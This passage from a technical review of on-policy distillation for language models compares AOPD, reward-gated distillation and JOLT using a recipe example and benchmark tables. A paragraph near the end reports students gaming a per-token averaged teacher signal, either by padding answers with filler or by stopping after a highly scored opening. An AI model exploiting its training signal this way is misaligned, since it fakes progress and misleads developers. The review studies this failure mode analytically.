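Even when distillation is turned off for correct answers, the student may be unable to finish what the teacher would start. Suppose a cook and a learner each choose between a hard recipe and an easy one. The cook chooses the hard recipe 90 per cent of the time and succeeds with it in 90 per cent of attempts. The learner chooses it 20 per cent of the time and succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts. The easy recipe works half the time for both, by luck. The table shows what happens as the learner's rates of choosing the hard recipe and succeeding with it move towards the cook's by the same fraction.

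| Distance moved towards the cook | Chooses the hard recipe | Succeeds with the hard recipe | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 42.0% |
| 10% | 27% | 18% | 41.4% |
| 20% | 34% | 26% | 41.8% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 50.0% |
| All the way | 90% | 90% | 86.0% |

At first, the learner does worse because it chooses the hard recipe more often while still bad at making it. It regains its original success rate only after moving about 21 per cent of the way. In real training the dip could be deeper, because the learner practises the hard recipe only when it chooses it.

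Full imitation still helps if the learner is capable of it. But suppose the learner is too small a model to succeed with the hard recipe more than 30 per cent of the time. If it chose that recipe as often as the cook does, its overall success rate would be 32 per cent, lower than before it started imitating.

A reward for success pushes the learner back towards the easy recipe, but this push is sometimes too weak to overcome the pull of imitation. In this example, a small training step on the sum of the two terms lowers the success rate if the imitation term's weight is more than about 0.36 times the reward's.

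*When to Follow the Teacher* proves that for any fixed positive weight on imitation, there is a two-step task in which a small update on reward plus imitation makes the student worse, even though the teacher is better than the student. In the proof, the student nearly always takes a safe route that it handles well, while the teacher nearly always takes a difficult route that only the teacher can manage. If "nearly always" means 99 per cent of the time, the student succeeds about 98 per cent of the time and the teacher 99 per cent, and an imitation weight of about 0.02 is enough to make the student worse.

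This result concerns one small update, so it doesn't show that the student would be worse at the end of training. It also assumes forward KL, whereas KDRL uses reverse KL, but a small reverse-KL step would also lower the student's success in the recipe example.

### Weighting the teacher's choices by the student's advantage

*When to Follow the Teacher* proposes Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation (AOPD) to avoid this problem. Let T(a) and S(a) be the teacher's and student's probabilities for token a at some point in an answer that the student wrote. Forward-KL distillation maximises

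Σ T(a) · log S(a)

while AOPD maximises

Σ T(a) · A(a) · log S(a)

Here A(a) is the advantage of token a if the student writes the rest of the answer. AOPD therefore makes one of the teacher's tokens more likely only if it would raise the student's chance of success, and makes it less likely if it would lower that chance.

AggreVaTe also uses advantages, but it assumes the expert will take over after the tested action. AOPD assumes the student will continue, so it would steer the student away from the short road between cliffs, which only the expert can drive safely. The Q-filter made a similar comparison for the block-stacking arm, but it needed a critic and could only switch imitation off, not reverse it.

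In the recipe example, choosing the hard recipe has an advantage of −0.32, because the learner succeeds with it 10 per cent of the time instead of its usual 42 per cent. AOPD therefore makes the learner choose it less often. But when the learner chooses it, the actions that lead to success have a large positive advantage, so AOPD still trains the learner to make it.

Measuring these advantages directly would mean trying each of the teacher's tokens and having the student finish the answer many times. AOPD estimates them from the student's ordinary answers instead. For each token a that the student wrote, it maximises

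(R − b) × [ T(a)/S(a) · log S(a) − Σ T(x) · log S(x) ]

R is the reward for the whole answer, b is the average reward of the student's other answers to the same problem, and the sum covers every possible token x. The ratio T(a)/S(a) uses the probabilities from when the student wrote the answer, and training does not change it.

If one of four answers is right, R − b is 1 for the right answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. If the student gave a token in the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the ratio is 2.5. Subtracting the 0.5 from the sum leaves a weight of 2.0 on that token, so training makes it much more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.02, the weight is 0.08, but the teacher's preferred alternatives become less likely because the student succeeded without them. In a wrong answer all the signs reverse, and training moves the student towards the teacher's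 alternatives.

On average, this estimate equals the objective. A token's advantage is the average reward of answers that contain it at that point, minus the average reward of all answers that reach that point. The ratio corrects for the fact that the student chose the token. A single estimate can be very noisy when the ratio is large, so AOPD caps the ratio at 4.

### What the improvement theorem covers

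The main theorem compares small updates of size η, where a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. The updates have exact solutions:

plain distillation: new S(a) ∝ S(a) + η T(a)

AOPD: new S(a) ∝ S(a) + η T(a) A(a)

The student's average advantage under its own policy is zero by definition. After plain distillation, the average advantage at each point has the same sign as Σ T(a) · A(a), which can be negative. After an AOPD update it is

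η Σ T(a) · A(a)² / ( 1 + η Σ T(a) · A(a) )

which is never negative when η is small, because it depends on squares. If the advantages along an answer are added up, everything cancels except the answer's reward minus the reward the student would have expected. An update that doesn't lower the average advantage at any point therefore can't lower the student's overall expected reward.

With η = 0.1, one AOPD update raises the learner's success rate in the recipe example from 42.0 to 44.1 per cent. After ten updates, the learner chooses the hard recipe only 8 per cent of the time but succeeds in 51 per cent of those attempts. That is now better than the easy recipe's 50 per cent, so the learner starts to return to the hard one. A real learner would have had few chances to practise the hard recipe by then, and might give up on it before reaching that point and settle for the easy one. A method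 that improves the student at every step can therefore still leave it well below the teacher's 86 per cent.

The theorem also doesn't show that the teacher helps, because an exact reward-only update has the same guarantee, with the student's probabilities in place of the teacher's. Neither guarantee covers training a neural network on noisy estimates, since changing one of the network's probabilities also changes others.

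According to a corollary, the student can surpass its teacher. If the student matches the teacher exactly, plain distillation no longer changes it, but an AOPD update can still raise the reward. The ratio T(a)/S(a) is then 1 and the second term of the estimate has no effect on the update, so AOPD becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, and any improvement beyond the teacher comes from the reward. Reward extrapolation instead continues past the teacher without checking any answers. The corollary assumes that the student already matches its teacher and doesn't prove that AOPD will get it that far.

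### The single-token test and the benchmark scores

The AOPD paper tested whether the teacher's choices help the student by replacing one token in each of 512 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher's most likely token. The student then finished each answer from that point.

| Where they changed the token | Wrong answer became right | No change | Right answer became wrong |
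|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.9% | 85.1% | 8.0% |
| Where teacher and student disagreed most | 9.6% | 80.6% | 9.8% |

At the points of greatest disagreement, the teacher's token helped about 49 times and harmed about 50 times, so following it made no difference on average. The paper reports no control in which the student rewrote the rest of the answer without the teacher's token, so some of the changes in both directions may come from rewriting alone.

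They then trained the same student on maths problems, with the same teacher and the same number of training steps for every method. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Training | New problems from the training collection | AIME 2024 | AMC | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 14.7 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.0 | 23.3 | 53.5 | 12.6 |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 71.8 | 22.3 | 51.4 | 10.6 |
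| KDRL | 72.8 | 25.0 | 55.8 | 12.1 |
| Distillation, forward KL | 73.2 | 32.1 | 61.8 | 16.0 |
| Distillation, reverse KL | 72.0 | 32.6 | 61.0 | 14.2 |
| AOPD | 78.4 | 35.0 | 65.1 | 15.8 |

AOPD scored 2.4 points above the better form of distillation on AIME 2024 and 5.2 points above it on new problems from the training collection. The paper gives no error ranges. On HumanEval, a set of Python coding problems, AOPD scored highest with a single attempt, but reward-only training did better with ten attempts. Forward-KL distillation did better on coding problems in other programming languages.

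KDRL did much worse than plain distillation on AIME here, although Xu and colleagues had found it slightly better. The two papers used different students, teachers and training settings, so it isn't clear which of these caused the reversal.

The AOPD paper doesn't give the teacher's own scores. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.3 per cent on AIME 2024 for what appears to be the same teacher. Its test settings differed somewhat, but its score for the untrained student was 13.4 per cent, close to AOPD's 14.7. The AOPD student reached 35.0 per cent, so it almost certainly remained far below its teacher.

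Wang and colleagues also trained the same student with GRPO alone and reached 41.9 per cent on AIME 2024, well above AOPD's score. They used different data, larger batches and longer answers. AOPD's lead over reward-only training therefore holds for a particular training budget, and reward-only training might do better than AOPD with a larger one.

### Using the reward to decide which answers to distil

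Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, use a simpler rule. For each answer the student writes, they compare the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the whole answer:

- If the answer is right, they distil from it only if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.
- If the answer is wrong, they distil from it only if the teacher gives it a lower probability.

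This rule drops right answers that the teacher would discourage and wrong answers that it would encourage. The reward is used only to choose which answers to drop, so the student learns only to match its teacher on the rest. The remaining answers' share of tokens fell from about 90 to 70 per cent during training.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. With up to about 8,000 tokens per answer, the gated student's average over six benchmarks rose from 45.6 to 53.7 per cent, compared with 50.9 for ungated distillation. The teacher averaged 77.4. The gated student's score for following formatting instructions fell from 52.2 to 48.7 per cent. The researchers don't compare the method with reward-only training.

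The rule keeps or drops whole answers, so it can't separate a good choice from a bad one in the same answer. In the recipe example, it would drop the learner's successes with the easy recipe because the cook rarely chooses that recipe. It would keep the failures with that recipe for the same reason, and distilling from them would still push the learner towards the hard recipe. AOPD also gets only one reward per answer, but its estimate, averaged over many answers, can show which choice was responsible for the success or failure.

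### When the teacher is the student with the answer

The teacher can be the same model as the student. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an answer, then the same network computes the probability of each token again with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct solution. The difference between the two sets of probabilities gives the training signal. Researchers call the extra information privileged because the student won't have it when deployed.

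This avoids the need for a larger model, but a network given the solution may skip steps that the student needs, as TGRL's teacher did in the maze with the button.

AOPD made this kind of teacher much more useful. With plain self-distillation, the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 15.6 per cent on AIME 2024, barely above the untrained model's 14.7. With AOPD it scored 35.0, the same as with the larger teacher, though it scored a few points lower than with that teacher on the other maths tests. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 30.6 per cent with reward-only training, 41.7 with plain self-distillation and 52.1 with AOPD. The experimenters had turned off the models' long-reasoning mode, so some of these gains may again come from recovering an ability the models already had.

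AOPD did not help everywhere. On 50 biology questions, a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 36 to 32 per cent with AOPD, a drop of only two questions, while plain self-distillation raised it to 44 per cent.

### Training the teacher to suit the student

AOPD keeps the teacher's probabilities and corrects how the student uses them. In *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026) change the teacher instead. They work out which teacher would make plain on-policy distillation move the student in the same direction as reward training. One that always does is

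ideal teacher(a) ∝ S(a) × exp( A(a)/β )

This teacher is the penalised optimum from the beginning of the report, with the current student as the reference and the student's advantage as the reward. The log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is A(a)/β plus a constant that doesn't affect the update, so distilling from this teacher moves the student toward higher reward.

In the recipe example with β = 1, the ideal teacher would choose the hard recipe 14 per cent of the time, succeed on 23 per cent of those attempts and succeed 46 per cent of the time overall. This teacher is hardly better than the learner and far worse than the cook, but the learner improves by moving even slightly towards it. The ideal teacher changes as the learner improves.

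Computing this teacher would again require the student's advantage for every possible token. Ardywibowo and colleagues approximate it with Joint On-Policy Learning and Teaching (JOLT), which uses one network as both teacher and student. With privileged information, the network acts as the teacher and trains on reward with a KL penalty for departing from the student. Without that information, it acts as the student and trains by distillation on its own answers. A version called JOLT+ also trains the student directly on reward. Ardywibowo and colleagues acknowledge that their result about the ideal teacher doesn't cover this joint training, because the teacher and student share parameters.

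They tested models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters on competition maths, coding, AppWorld (operating apps through code) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). The table gives scores in per cent for a single attempt.

| Training | MATH | Coding | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (GRPO) | 68.4 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 8.3 |
| Plain self-distillation | 61.2 | 45.3 | 29.5 | 2.8 |
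| JOLT | 72.1 | 47.6 | 51.9 | 6.6 |
| JOLT+ | 72.6 | 49.1 | 72.1 | 11.0 |

Plain self-distillation lowered the model's Terminal-Bench score from the 5.2 it had before training. JOLT without a direct reward for the student beat reward-only training on maths and coding, but not on the two longer kinds of task. JOLT+ had the highest average on all four, although the Terminal-Bench figures come from only one training run per method.

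Reward-only training had less information than JOLT, whose teacher received worked solutions on maths and the files that checked the result on the command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the teacher received advice that GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, wrote based on earlier attempts. Some of JOLT+'s gain may come from that advice rather than from the way it trains the teacher.

In a separate comparison on MATH, halfway through training, plain self-distillation scored 63.0 per cent, and adding a reward for the student raised this to 66.5. JOLT+, which also trains the teacher, scored 73.8 with the same student reward and distillation weight. Since the teacher and student are the same network, the teacher's reward may also have improved the student directly.

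Ardywibowo and colleagues also compared each method's updates with an estimate of the update that would raise the student's expected reward fastest. GRPO's errors were mostly random and would average out over many samples. Plain self-distillation gave much more consistent updates, but on average they differed more and more from the estimate as training went on. That difference depends on both the size and direction of the updates, and in direction alone, individual distillation updates matched the estimate better than individual reward-only updates did.

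### Why a stronger teacher can teach worse

Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with two teachers, made by training larger or more capable Qwen3 models with GRPO. The table gives average scores in per cent on seven maths tests. The clipped version limits the size of each token's advantage, and the compressed version replaces large advantages with their logarithms.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Plain distillation | Clipped | Compressed |
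|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

The larger teacher scored 15 points higher but produced slightly worse students. All the students beat reward-only training, which reached 22.4 per cent, but none scored close to its teacher. The paper's text describes a worse result, with the larger teacher's student stuck near 2 per cent on AIME 2025, but its table gives 9.4 to 13.5 per cent for such students on that test.

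To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues measured how well each teacher's scores separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones:

average of log(T/S) per token in right answers − the same average in wrong answers

A positive value means that distillation favours right answers. The value stayed negative for the larger teacher, so distillation on average encouraged the student's wrong answers more than its right ones. The value for the smaller teacher started negative but later became positive, and the student then improved quickly. Two weaker teachers without GRPO training had values near zero, and their students improved at first but soon stopped improving.

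Cui and colleagues found a similar warning sign before training began. In their successful experiment, the teacher gave higher scores to the untrained student's correct and shorter answers, while in the one that collapsed, it gave higher scores to the repetitive ones. Developers could therefore test a teacher on a sample of the student's answers before using it, as long as they can check which answers are right.

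Averaging the scores over tokens can also make them misleading. Suppose the teacher's advantages for a wrong answer of 500 tokens add up to −50, or −0.1 per token. If the student adds 4,500 filler tokens that the teacher would have been just as likely to write, the average rises to −0.01, although the answer is no better. Wang and colleagues saw students exploit this by writing ever longer answers. In another run, the student learned to stop after a short opening that the teacher scored highly, before any difficult reasoning.

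A stronger student can make better use of a stronger teacher. When Wang and colleagues replaced the base model with a version already trained to follow instructions and solve problems, the larger teacher's student did slightly better, averaging 34.4 per cent on four competitions against 33.4 for the smaller teacher's student. The smaller teacher also averaged 33.4, so its student matched it. The larger teacher averaged 54.0, almost 20 points above its student.

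*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out that a teacher in on-policy distillation has to continue from the student's partial reasoning, including its mistakes, whereas benchmarks test whether the teacher can solve a problem from the start. The paper proposes training the teacher to reach correct answers from such unfinished attempts before it teaches. This would help with mistakes that the teacher doesn't know how to correct. This training alone wouldn't stop the teacher from recommending steps that the student can't follow up, because the teacher would still use its own skills to complete the attempts.
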